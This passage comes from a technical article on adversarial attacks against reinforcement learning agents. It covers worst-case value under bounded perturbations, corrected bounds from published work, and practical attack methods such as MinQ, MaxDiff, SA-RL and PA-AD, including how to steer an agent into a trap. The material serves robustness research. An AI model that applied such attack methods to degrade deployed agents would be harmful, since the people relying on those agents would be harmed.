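Because the entries of d sum to zero, we can subtract the mean (1 + x)/3 from each one-step value without affecting this change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible change is then ρ times the length of the vector of deviations from the mean. The square of that length is

0² + 1² + x² − (1 + x)²/3 = 2(1 − x + x²)/3

The reachable values of state 1 therefore lie between the two edges

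V(1) = (1 + x)/3 ± ρ√(2(1 − x + x²)/3)

| x = γV(2) | Lowest V(1) | Highest V(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.830 |

The lower edge has a middle value of 0.359, whereas a straight edge would have 0.337, the average of 0.170 and 0.503. The second derivative of √(1 − x + x²) is 3/(4(1 − x + x²)^(3/2)), which is positive everywhere, so each edge curves along its entire length and a straight line can meet it at most twice. No finite number of lines can therefore contain an edge, so the reachable set is not a polytope. Restricting the adversary in state 2 would shorten the range of x, but the remaining parts of the edges would still be curved.

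The proof goes wrong because the worst distribution in state 1 depends on x. When x = 0, going to state 2 is as bad as ending with nothing, and the adversary's best probabilities are about 0.415, 0.170 and 0.415. When x = 1, going to state 2 is as good as ending with a reward of 1, and the best probabilities are about 0.497, 0.252 and 0.252. As x goes from 0 to 1, the worst distribution moves along the edge of the disc.

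A state's highest-value and lowest-value distributions depend on the values of the other states, but the proof of Theorem 13 treats them as fixed while the policy elsewhere varies. Each fixed distribution contributes one hyperplane, so the proof concludes that finitely many hyperplanes contain the boundary. This conclusion still holds if D(s) has finitely many corners, because the extreme distributions are always corners and each corner can be given its own hyperplane. If D(s) is a disc, there are infinitely many extreme distributions and therefore infinitely many hyperplanes. Dadashi and colleagues avoid this problem because their extreme distributions are single actions, of which there are finitely many.

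### Can a real observation attack produce such a curve?

Theorem 12 concerns observation attacks, so the counterexample must come from one. An observation attack can produce a disc if the agent observes two numbers, the attacker can shift them by a limited Euclidean distance, and the action probabilities change linearly with the shift. But an ordinary network output is enough for a counterexample, even with a single sensor.

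Suppose the agent reads one number t and computes a score for each action in state 1: 0 for ending with reward 1, t for ending with reward 0, and 2t for going to state 2. A softmax, the standard last step of a policy network, turns the scores into probabilities proportional to 1, e^t and e^(2t). The true reading is t = 0, which again makes the three actions equally likely, and the attacker may report any number from −1 to 1. Writing u for e^t, the average one-step value is

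(1 + xu²) / (1 + u + u²)

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives xu² − 2(1 − x)u − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is

u = (1 − x + √(1 − x + x²)) / x

At x = 1 the most damaging report is the true reading, t = 0. As x falls, the best false reading rises, reaching the limit t = 1 when x is about 0.5. Over this range the lower edge of the reachable set is

V(1) = 2(1 + x − √(1 − x + x²)) / 3

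which contains the same square root as before and is curved for the same reason. Below x = 0.5 the attacker always reports t = 1, and the edge is straight.

Theorem 12 therefore fails for a standard kind of agent and attack. It does hold when every state has only two actions, because D(s) is then a range of probabilities. It also holds for agents that always take their highest-scoring action, if the attacker can choose separately in each state, because the corners are then single actions.

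The softmax example also shows a limit of Theorem 4. The permitted distributions form an arc through the base policy, and no two false readings move the distribution in exactly the same direction. Every permitted distribution is therefore on the outermost boundary, including the one produced by leaving the reading unchanged, so the theorem rules out nothing in that state.

Sun and colleagues illustrate Theorem 12 with an MDP that has two states and three actions. They trained an agent on it, sampled 100,000 random perturbations of the agent's observations, and plotted the resulting value functions. The edges of the plotted set look straight, but a plot like this can't distinguish a straight edge from a slightly bent one. An edge bends only to the extent that the worst distribution changes along it. With a small budget, the values of the other states can vary only a little, so that distribution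 may hardly change.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) adopts the polytope picture, calling the reachable set the "value perturbation polytope" and describing robust training as shrinking it and raising its lowest vertex. This goal also makes sense when the set has curved edges, because there is still a single lowest value function as long as the adversary chooses independently in each state from a closed set. In the disc example, it is the point where x = 0 and V(1) = 0.170.

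Curved sets are also easy to bracket between flat-sided ones. The disc of radius 0.2 contains the hexagon of distributions within total variation distance 0.141 of the base policy and fits inside the hexagon of radius 0.163. The highest and lowest one-step values in state 1 differ by 1 for every x, so these hexagons allow the average to change by at most 0.141 and 0.163, and the disc's limit always lies between the two. The adversary can use any policy in the inner hexagon, so each one gives an upper bound on the worst-case value. The lowest value over the outer hexagon is a lower bound, because that hexagon contains every policy the budget permits and some that it doesn't. Polygons with more sides bring the bounds closer together.

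### When choices in different states are linked

In many realistic attacks, the attacker cannot choose the change in each state independently. For example, a sticker on a camera lens affects every observation in the same way. The agent's network uses the same weights in every state, but this does not link the attacker's choices as long as the attacker can pick a new false observation each time.

The work-and-slip example shows what linking does to the shape. Given a value function with V(A) above V(B), the Bellman equations determine the policy behind it:

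x = (V(A) − 0.9V(B)) / (1 + 0.9V(A) − 0.9V(B))

y = V(B) / (9V(A) − 9V(B))

A limit on x alone, such as x ≥ 0.8, becomes a linear inequality when we multiply through by the denominator, and so does a limit on y. Independent budgets therefore give straight edges. A limit on x + y involves two different denominators, and multiplying through by both gives products of V(A) and V(B), so the edge becomes a quadratic curve.

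Suppose the adversary has a total variation budget of 0.1 to divide between the two states, instead of 0.1 in each. The lower edge then comes from policies with x + y = 1.7. It runs from (6.68, 5.94), where the adversary uses the whole budget in A, to (8.11, 7.12), where it uses the whole budget in B. The edge bends by less than 0.01, too little to see in a plot. Sharing the budget weakens this adversary only slightly, because mistakes in A cause most of the loss in value. The lowest value function rises only from (6.56, 5.76) to (6.68, 5.94).

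The links are stronger when an agent can't tell two states apart. Let the agent press a left button with the same probability p in A and B, where left means work in A and stay in B. Then x = p and y = 1 − p, and the whole reachable set shrinks to an arc of the hyperbola found above. If the base policy presses left with probability 0.8 and the adversary can change this by 0.1 in either direction, the possible value functions run along the arc between these ends:

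| Probability of pressing left | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.05 | 2.95 |
| 0.8 (base policy) | 4.87 | 3.13 |
| 0.9 | 6.11 | 2.89 |

No value function in this set is lowest in both states. An attacker should lower the probability to 0.7 if it expects the agent to start in A, and raise it to 0.9 if it expects B. When choices are linked, the worst case may therefore be undefined unless we specify where the agent starts.

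### Polynomial boundaries in general

Anderson and Montúfar treat the general case, without a budget, of an agent that can't tell some states apart and chooses its actions from its current observation alone. For a fixed vector V, the Bellman equations are linear in the policy's probabilities. V is therefore reachable if these equations have a solution in which the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1 for each observation.

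Cramer's rule expresses the unknown probabilities as ratios of determinants whose entries are linear in V. Requiring these ratios to be non-negative gives polynomial inequalities in V. Some systems have more than one solution or need fewer equations, so the full set is a finite union of pieces, each defined by its own polynomial equations and inequalities. Such a set is called semi-algebraic. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* had already proved that the set is semi-algebraic, and Anderson and Montúfar supply the explicit inequalities.

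One worked example has two states, two actions and two observations. If each observation identifies the state, every polynomial factors into linear terms and the set is a quadrilateral. If the observations are ambiguous, with the first appearing 70% of the time in one state and 20% of the time in the other, this factorisation no longer holds. Parts of the boundary then become arcs of hyperbolas, including a dent on the lower left.

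The degree of the curves depends on how many states share an observation. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, if the policy changes for only one observation, each value is a ratio of polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. If only one state can produce it, the degree is at most one and the value function moves along a straight segment, as in the line theorem.

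A total variation budget adds further linear inequalities on the probabilities, whether the budget applies in each state or to a weighted total across states, so the reachable set is still semi-algebraic. Checking whether a given vector is reachable is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. Finding the lowest reachable value is harder, because the value function and the policy are both unknown and the Bellman equations multiply them together.

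Anderson and Montúfar's experiments suggest how much this matters for gradient search. They generated random problems with 8 to 24 states but only two or three observations, and ran policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that most improves the reward, from 50 random starting policies. The runs ended at more than one value in 64% of the problems with 8 states and 86% of those with 24. In a related experiment, on problems with 4 to 12 states and values of at most 100, the average difference between the best and worst of 50 runs was between 6 and 27, depending on the size of the problem. When the agent could see the state, the average difference was never more than about 0.3.

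These runs searched for the highest reward, but the results apply equally to an adversary seeking the lowest. The rewards were drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, and the discount factor was 0.9. Replacing every reward r with 10 − r therefore turns each value V into 100 − V and leaves the distribution of test problems unchanged. An adversary who must treat indistinguishable states alike would therefore get stuck just as often, and the attack it found could leave the agent with much more reward than the most damaging attack would.

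## How low can a bounded change push the value, and how is the worst case computed?

When an adversary can choose its changes independently in each state, its problem is itself an MDP. Standard MDP algorithms find the exact worst case, at least when the states are few enough to list.

### The adversary's own decision problem

In the adversary's MDP, the agent is part of the environment. The states and discount factor are the same as in the original MDP. In state s, the adversary picks a distribution p from D(s), the set of action distributions it can impose there, and receives −Σ_a p(a) r(s,a), the negative of the agent's expected reward. The next state is s′ with probability Σ_a p(a) P(s′|s,a). A policy for this MDP assigns one allowed distribution to each state, and its value is the negative of the agent's value under attack.

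Sun and colleagues set the problem up this way and give every forbidden distribution a reward of minus infinity. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary picks a false observation instead of a distribution, and forbidden choices earn a finite reward low enough that an optimal adversary never makes them. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the same MDP with the forbidden choices left out. They also noticed that if the agent always takes the same action on the same input, two false observations that trigger the same action do the same damage, so the attacker only needs to learn a value for each action.

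Reversing the sign of the rewards turns the adversary's optimal value into the agent's worst-case value W, which satisfies

W(s) = min_{p in D(s)} Σ_a p(a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) ]

This is the agent's Bellman equation with a minimum over the allowed distributions. The values inside the brackets are those under attack, because the adversary can also change the policy at the next step.

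Zhang and colleagues leave attackers with memory to future work, but remembering the past doesn't help an attacker that has a separate budget at each step and faces a fixed agent that reacts only to its current observation. The attacker's problem is then an MDP, and an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

### Why one adversary is worst from every starting state

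Let T be the operation that substitutes a vector of values into the right-hand side of the equation and returns the result. Suppose two vectors differ by at most c in every state. For a fixed distribution p, the rewards cancel and the two averages differ by at most γc. The minima over p also differ by at most γc, because the distribution that minimizes the average for one vector gives the other an average at most γc higher. T therefore multiplies the largest difference between two vectors by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. It follows that exactly one vector satisfies the equation, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting vector.

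This vector, W, is the worst case. If the adversary chooses the minimising distribution in every state, W satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation of the resulting policy and is therefore that policy's value function. Suppose the adversary instead uses another allowed policy for one step and then returns to the minimising one. No state's value falls below W, because W is already the minimum over the allowed distributions for that step. Repeating the argument extends this to any number of steps and, in the limit, to using the other policy forever. Every allowed policy therefore has a value of at least W in every state, so the same minimising policy is worst from every starting state.

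### Closing in from above and below

Applying T repeatedly can also give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case value before it converges. If we start from the base policy's value function, each result is at most the previous one, because leaving the policy unchanged is always allowed, and every result is an upper bound. If we start from a vector that is certainly too low, such as the value of receiving the smallest possible reward forever, the results rise and are all lower bounds.

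In the work-and-slip example with a total variation budget of 0.1 in each state, the minimizing change always moves 0.1 of probability from work to slip and from recover to stay. The bounds on W(A) then change as follows.

| Applications of T | Lower bound, starting from 0 | Upper bound, starting from the base policy's values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.01 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 7.12 |
| 20 | 5.78 | 6.76 |
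| 40 | 6.47 | 6.58 |

Both columns converge to 6.56. With γ = 0.99, the gap would shrink by only 1% per application, so long horizons make the calculation slower.

The minimisation in each state depends on the perturbation set. For a total variation ball, the adversary takes probability from the action with the highest one-step value, then from the next highest if the first has none left, and gives all of it to the action with the lowest. For an observation attack, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues tries every permitted false observation. That works for a small table of states but not for images, so practical attackers use gradients or learning instead.

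An inexact minimisation can still be useful if we know the direction of its error. If a search sometimes misses the most damaging false observation, the iteration converges to a value at or above W, and the attack it finds brings the policy's value to that level or lower. If the calculation never overestimates the minimum, the result is at or below W, so it is a certificate.

The same reasoning applies when the adversary's choices in different states are linked. Ignoring the link gives the adversary extra options, so the Bellman equation still yields a lower bound, though it may be loose. For the agent that must press the left button with the same probability in A and B, the lowest values within the budget were 4.05 from A and 2.89 from B. An adversary that could set this probability to 0.7 in A and 0.9 in B would reduce them to 2.89 and 1.37.

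### Why the action values must be those under attack

The worst case can't always be found by computing the agent's ordinary action values once and then pushing it towards the action with the lowest value in each state. In Rawat's engine-replacement model, for example, suppose the manager keeps low-mileage engines and replaces high-mileage ones, and an unlimited adversary can force either action. According to the action values under the manager's own policy, the worse action is to replace at low mileage and to keep at high mileage. Forcing both gives values of −5 and 2.

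But once the adversary makes the policy replace every low-mileage engine, replacing a high-mileage engine becomes worse than keeping it, with a value of −5 rather than 2. The adversary finds this by recomputing the action values under the current attack, then switches to replacing every engine, which lowers the values of both states to −5. This method, called policy iteration, alternates between evaluating the current attack and choosing a new one. It always reaches the worst case in an MDP with finitely many choices, and here it takes two rounds.

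Russo and Proutiere found the same weakness in a six-by-six grid world. The agent receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches one of two corners, and the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one square. An attack based on the unattacked agent's action values did less damage than the attack found by solving the problem exactly.

### An adversary who sometimes takes control

The minimisation has a closed form when the adversary takes control with probability ρ at each step. Tessler and colleagues call this model a probabilistic action-robust MDP. The agent's own distribution keeps weight 1 − ρ, and the adversary puts the rest on the worst action:

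W(s) = (1 − ρ) Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + ρ min_a Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) is the action value under attack. Liu and colleagues derive the formula for episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, where it can be solved backwards from the last step. With discounting, the solution relies on the contraction argument instead of a last step.

In the work-and-slip example with ρ = 0.1, the worst-case values are 6.71 and 5.90, as found earlier, slightly above those for the total variation ball. The corresponding action values in A are 7.04 for work and 5.31 for slip. Their average under the base policy is 6.87, so the formula gives 0.9 × 6.87 + 0.1 × 5.31 = 6.71. Using the base policy's action values instead gives 8.03, the value when the adversary interferes only at the first step.

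The formula also makes the agent's best response simple. The last term contains no agent probabilities, so the agent should put all its weight on the action with the highest value:

W*(s) = (1 − ρ) max_a Q(s,a) + ρ min_a Q(s,a)

Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is optimal and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits to its policy first. They also show that the model is a special case of a robust MDP, in which an adversary selects the transition probabilities and rewards from a given set.

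If the transition probabilities and rewards are unknown, the agent has to learn them from experience. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. With high probability, the pessimistic estimate is below the worst-case value of the algorithm's current policy. For small error tolerances, the number of episodes the algorithm needs matches the theoretical minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning up to logarithmic factors, so protecting against this adversary requires little extra experience.

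### An adversary who disturbs every action

Tessler and colleagues' noisy action-robust MDP applies to continuous actions, such as the force of a motor. The agent draws an action b, the adversary draws an action b̄ without seeing b, and the environment receives (1 − α)b + αb̄. For a fixed agent, finding the worst adversary still means solving an MDP, but in each state the adversary must find the b̄ that minimises the action value Q(s, (1 − α)b + αb̄), averaged over the agent's draws of b. This minimum depends on how Q varies between b and b̄, so there is no general formula like the one for mixtures.

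The agent may also need to randomise. Consider a single decision with actions from −1 to 1, where the reward is the executed action's distance from 0 and α = 1/2, so the executed action is the average of the agent's action and the adversary's action b̄. If the agent chooses a fixed action, the adversary can choose its negative and reduce the reward to 0. If the agent chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, the executed action is (b̄ − 1)/2 or (b̄ + 1)/2, and the expected reward is (1 − b̄)/4 + (1 + b̄)/4 = 1/2, whatever the adversary does. Tessler and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general.

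Total variation distance is a poor measure of this kind of interference. If the agent always applies a force of 0.50 and the adversary changes it to 0.51, the two action distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though the robot may behave almost identically.

### Where the lost value goes

The Bellman equation gives the size of the worst case but does not explain it. For that, compare the base policy π with any attacked policy π′. Write V and V′ for their value functions. The Bellman equation for V′ is V′ = r_π′ + γP^π′ V′. Subtracting V from both sides, and adding and subtracting γP^π′ V on the right, gives

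V′ − V = (r_π′ + γP^π′ V − V) + γP^π′ (V′ − V)

The expression in the first brackets is the effect of following π′ for one step and then returning to π. In state s it equals

g(s) = Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q^π(s,a)

Collecting the terms in V′ − V and inverting the matrix, as in the formula for the value function itself, leaves

V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = Σ_s N′(s₀,s) g(s)

where N′(s₀,s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s by the attacked agent when it starts in s₀. This is the performance-difference identity. It extends the earlier formula for a policy change in a single state to changes in every state. The total loss is the loss per visit multiplied by the number of visits, added up over the states.

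In the example, work is worth 1.81 more than slip under the base policy, so moving 0.1 of probability from work to slip lowers the value by 0.181 per visit to A. In B, recover is worth 0.81 more than stay, so moving 0.1 from recover to stay lowers the value by 0.081 per visit. At every step after the first, the attacked agent is in A with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. An agent that starts in A therefore makes 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 discounted visits to A and 1.8 to B.

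| State | Discounted visits under attack | Loss per visit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 0.181 | 1.484 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.081 | 0.146 |
| Both | 10 | | 1.630 |

The total exactly equals the fall in value from 8.19 to 6.56, and 91% of it comes from mistakes in A. The agent spends most of its time in A, and a mistake there lowers the value more than one elsewhere because the agent loses the reward for working and also ends up in the worse state.

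The visits in the identity must be those of the attacked agent. The unattacked agent's visits, 9.1 to A and 0.9 to B, would give a predicted loss of 1.72, as would a gradient calculated at the base policy. This prediction is somewhat too high here because the attack drives the agent out of A, where mistakes reduce the value most. In other problems it is too low, because an attack can lead the agent into states that it rarely visits on its own and where mistakes reduce the value far more.

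### Bounding the loss without finding the attack

Suppose that no attack can change the action distribution by more than δ in total variation in any state. As with one-step values, the loss per visit to s is then at most δ times the spread of the action values, max_a Q^π(s,a) − min_a Q^π(s,a). Discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest spread in any state, the identity gives

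V(s₀) − V′(s₀) ≤ δΔ / (1 − γ)

In the example, δ = 0.1 and the largest spread is 1.81, in state A, so the loss is at most 0.1 × 1.81/0.1 = 1.81. The worst-case value from A is at least 8.19 − 1.81 = 6.38, and the true worst-case value is 6.56. The bound would be exact if the agent spent all its time in A. It can't be improved in general, because a single-state MDP attains it.

Every term on the right-hand side except δ describes the agent's ordinary operation, so computing the bound doesn't require simulating an attack. The bound is guaranteed only if the action values are correct. Many training methods produce a neural network, called a critic, that estimates these values. Using those estimates in the formula gives an estimate of the lower bound, not a certificate.

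The published bounds need less information but are much looser. Russo and Proutiere bound the loss by

2δ(R + γ max_s |V^π(s)|) / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest absolute expected reward. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 uses only the largest absolute reward, which they multiply by 2δ[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 182δ.

| Bound | What must be known about the agent or environment | Largest possible loss from A |
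|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | the whole MDP and the policy | 1.63 |
| δ × largest spread / (1 − γ) | the base policy's action values | 1.81 |
| Russo and Proutiere | the largest reward and the largest base value | 16.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, as printed | the largest reward | 18.2 |

The agent can lose at most 8.19, so the last two bounds, which are larger, are uninformative in this example. They are this large partly because they depend on the size of the values rather than on the differences between them. Adding 100 to every reward would make both bounds far larger, although no attack would become more harmful. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward, so that rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5, lowers Russo and Proutiere's bound to 6.74, which is below the maximum loss of 8.19.

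Zhang and colleagues' constant is also slightly too small. Their proof averages the immediate loss of reward over states with weights that add up to 1, but discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so this term must be divided by 1 − γ. The constant then becomes 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward. For γ = 0.9 and a largest absolute reward of 1, this gives 200 instead of 182.

The printed bound fails in a small example. In a good state, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while "leave" gives a reward of −1 and moves it to a bad state, where it receives −1 forever. The agent always stays when it sees the good state, but leaves with probability 0.001 when it sees the bad one. An attacker who shows it the bad state while it is in the good one changes its policy by a total variation distance of 0.001. The value of the good state then falls from 10 to about 9.802. This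 loss of about 0.198 exceeds the printed bound of 0.182 but is within the corrected bound of 0.200. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an agent loses little value if its action distribution hardly changes between neighbouring observations, and the correction does not affect this conclusion.

To apply any of these bounds to an observation attack, we need a value for δ. If the policy changes by at most L in total variation for each unit of distance between observations, an attacker who can move the observation by up to ε has δ ≤ Lε. Russo and Proutiere use this step to argue that smooth policies should be harder to attack.

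### Budgets measured by KL divergence

Many training methods measure the difference between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions p and q is Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)). Pinsker's inequality converts it to total variation distance:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

A KL budget of 0.02 in each state therefore keeps the total variation distance within 0.1, so all the bounds above apply with δ = 0.1. The conversion loses some precision. In the example, if we measure the divergence from the base policy to the attacked one, a budget of 0.02 lets the adversary lower the probabilities of work and recover only to about 0.83. The true worst-case value from A is then 7.02, but the total variation ball gives a lower bound of 6.56.

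Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, halving the KL budget reduces the bound on the loss by only about 29%. The inequality is useless if the KL divergence exceeds 2, since the total variation distance is never more than 1.

Zhang and colleagues use the inequality for agents with continuous actions, whose policies are often normal distributions. If an attack shifts the mean by d in one dimension and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), and the total variation distance is at most d/(2σ). For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the bound is 0.05 and the true distance is about 0.04. When actions are random, a small shift therefore produces a small distance, unlike in the earlier example with forces of 0.50 and 0.51, where the action was deterministic and any shift produced a distance of 1.

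### Budgets for a whole episode

So far the adversary has received a fresh budget at every step. A real attacker may be able to interfere only a few times before someone notices. What it should do in a state then depends on how many attacks it has left, so the current state no longer contains all the information it needs. The remedy is to add the number of remaining attacks, b, to the state. For b ≥ 1, the Bellman equation compares waiting with attacking:

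wait: Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) W(s′, b) ]

attack: min_{p in D(s)} Σ_a p(a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) W(s′, b − 1) ]

W(s,b) is the smaller of the two values, and W(s,0) is the agent's ordinary value. The enlarged MDP has b + 1 copies of each state, and the same contraction argument applies.

Suppose the adversary in the work-and-slip example can dictate the agent's action outright, but only a limited number of times.

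| Attacks available | Worst-case value from A | Worst-case value from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.19 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 6.56 | 5.84 |
| 2 | 5.26 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.21 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The adversary's best plan is to force a slip whenever the agent is in A and never attack in B. With one attack left, making the agent stay in B would lower its value by 0.73, while waiting until it returns to A and then forcing a slip lowers it by 1.45, even after discounting. An adversary whose budget renews at every step has no reason to wait, so it attacks in both states. A single forced slip at the start lowers the value by almost exactly as much as moving 0.1 of probability at every step forever.

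A budget can also limit the total size of the changes, for instance the sum of the total variation distances over an episode. The remaining budget is then a continuous number, which a computer has to round. Rounding down the amount each change subtracts from the budget lets the adversary do at least as much as the real budget allows, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case value. Rounding that amount up gives an upper bound.

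Adding information to the state also works when the attacker's choices are linked in certain ways. If an attacker must pick one sensor offset and keep it for the whole episode, we can record the offset in the state. If it must instead divide a budget between the states and treat each state the same way on every visit, we have to record what it chose for each state visited so far, and the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of states.

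### Why attacking is easier than defending

McMahan and colleagues enlarge the state to handle attackers who can tamper with the true state, the observation, the action and the reward within a single time step. They divide each step into four stages, one for each kind of tampering, and the attacker's state records what has happened so far in the step. Each stage has a discount factor of γ^(1/4), so the four stages together discount by γ. If the agent remembers past observations, its memory also becomes part of the attacker's state.

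The enlarged MDP is only polynomially larger than the original if rewards take finitely many values or the attacker can't alter them. An attacker who knows the environment and the agent's policy can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, and one who doesn't can learn it from a polynomial number of interactions. These bounds are polynomial in the number of states and observations, and an agent that sees images has far too many of these to enumerate.

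The defender has to find a policy whose worst-case value is as high as possible. McMahan and colleagues prove that when observation attacks are allowed, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute. In their proof, the attacker can show only one false observation in each true state, so it has no choices to make. The difficulty comes from the defender having to act well without knowing the true state, a problem already known to be hard.

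Without observation attacks, the defender sees the true state and the difficulty disappears. If the attacker wants to minimise the agent's reward, McMahan and colleagues show that the optimal defence takes polynomial time to compute under the same condition on rewards. For episodes of fixed length, this remains true whatever the attacker's goal.

Under observation attacks, there may be no policy that has the highest worst-case value from every starting state. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example with γ = 0.99, an agent that always takes the first action has worst-case values of 0, 100 and 100. An agent that chooses at random has a worst-case value of 50 in every state, and no policy does at least as well as both agents in all three states. The adversary faces no such trade-off when its choices are independent across states, because a single attack minimizes the agent's value from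 every starting state.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate both problems on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent must reach the opposite corner within 20 steps and loses 20 points each time it enters a lava cell. Without an attack, its best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two regions near the edges. The optimal observation attack lowers the agent's total to −100, and the optimal action attack to −160. An agent that plans for the attacks takes a path between the two regions and still earns 3.

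## How close do practical attacks on trained agents come to the worst case?

The exact methods of the previous section need a list of states and, for each state, a list of the false observations an attacker may show. These lists would be impossibly long for an agent that plays Atari games from the screen, which typically sees four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, at every step. Attackers of neural-network agents therefore search for the lowest reachable value approximately. They may miss it because they minimise a substitute for the agent's long-term reward, or because they fail to find the observation that minimises even the substitute. The expected reward under any attack within the budget is still an upper bound on the worst-case value, but a weak attack gives a loose bound.

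### Attacks on one decision at a time

The first attacks on reinforcement learning agents came from image classification, where an attacker wants a single wrong label. These attacks solve a separate problem at each step. Sun and colleagues sort them into four types by their objective in each state.

| Attack | Aim in each state | What the aim ignores |
|---|---|---|
| MinBest | the lowest probability for the agent's best action | which actions gain the probability |
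| MaxWorst | the highest probability for the action with the lowest action value | which actions lose the probability |
| MinQ | the lowest average action value | how later attacks change the action values |
| MaxDiff | the largest change in the action distribution | whether the change helps or harms the agent |

Suppose three actions have values of 10, 5 and 0, and the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 6.5. An attacker who moves 0.2 of probability from the best action to the worst lowers the average to 4.5. Taking it from the middle action instead lowers the average only to 5.5. The two attacks score equally under MaxWorst, but the first scores better under MinQ.

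MinQ needs action values, which some agents never learn. Robust SARSA, an attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced together with MaxDiff, trains a separate network to estimate them. The attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses estimated action values, following their gradient back through the agent's network to the observation.

All four types usually find the false observation with gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would affect the aim. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every input up or down by the full budget. This step finds the best false observation if the aim depends linearly on the observation and the budget limits each input separately. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and moves the observation back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. Either method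 can miss the best false observation because a neural network is not linear.

### Steering an agent into a trap

A perfect search would still not make these attacks optimal. Sun and colleagues prove this with small MDPs, one of which works as follows. At a fork, the agent can "stop", which ends the episode with a reward of 5, or "advance" to a second decision. There, "safe" ends the episode with a reward of 10 and "trap" ends it with −10. There is no discounting. (The original proof uses letters for the rewards, and these numbers satisfy its conditions.)

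Suppose the base policy chooses advance at the fork and safe at the second decision, each with probability 0.8. The second decision is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Stopping is worth 5, so advance is the better action, and the value at the fork is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8.

An adversary now has a total variation budget of 0.2 in each state. At the second decision, it lowers the probability of safe to 0.6, which reduces the value there to 2. Stopping is then the better choice for the agent, so the adversary should make the agent advance more often, even though the unattacked agent rightly prefers to advance.

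| Attack | Probability of advance | Probability of safe | Value at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| MinBest, MaxWorst or MinQ, using the base policy's action values | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Second decision only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| MaxDiff, measured by KL divergence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Three of the one-step attacks do less damage than an attack that leaves the policy unchanged at the fork. They make the agent less likely to take its best action there, which keeps it away from the trap. MaxDiff is even less effective. It maximizes KL divergence, and moving a probability from 0.8 to 1.0 gives a larger divergence than moving it to 0.6, so the attack removes the agent's mistakes and raises its reward to the maximum.

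An attacker could anticipate the trap by using the action values of the worst possible policy, which always picks the trap. This works here, but it fails if the budget is only 0.02. The second decision is then still worth 5.6 under attack, so the attacker should discourage advancing. The right way to push the policy at the fork depends on how much damage the attacker can do later, which a one-step aim doesn't take into account.

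### Learning the attack by trial and error

Since the attacker's problem is itself an MDP, a second reinforcement learning agent can learn which false observations to show the first. After enough episodes in the example above, it would learn that pushing the first agent past the fork increases the attacker's return.

Russo and Proutiere trained an attacker with reinforcement learning in 2019. They describe earlier gradient methods as first-order approximations of an optimal attack, because those methods rely on the action values of the unattacked agent. Their attacker needs to observe only the states and rewards, not the agent's network or the rules of the environment. It outputs a whole observation, so they used a learning algorithm designed for continuous actions. The last layer of the attacker's network shrinks any change that exceeds the budget.

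Where possible, they also simplified the problem by hand. In Pong, the positions of the ball and the two paddles can replace the image. An attacker who knows the agent's network can use the gradient from a one-step attack to help choose which changes to try. Because this biases the search, they used the gradient only at randomly chosen steps.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied the same approach to simulated robots in an attack known as SA-RL. Sun and colleagues say that an attack like this has an optimal formulation, meaning that fully solving its optimization problem gives the worst case. None of the four one-step types has this property. But SA-RL has to learn a separate output for every number in the observation, so with images it may never get near the solution.

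### PA-AD: first a direction, then an observation

Sun and colleagues designed an attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), to make the learning problem smaller while keeping the optimal formulation. A "director" uses reinforcement learning to learn how the agent's behaviour should change, and an "actor" computes the false observation that produces that change.

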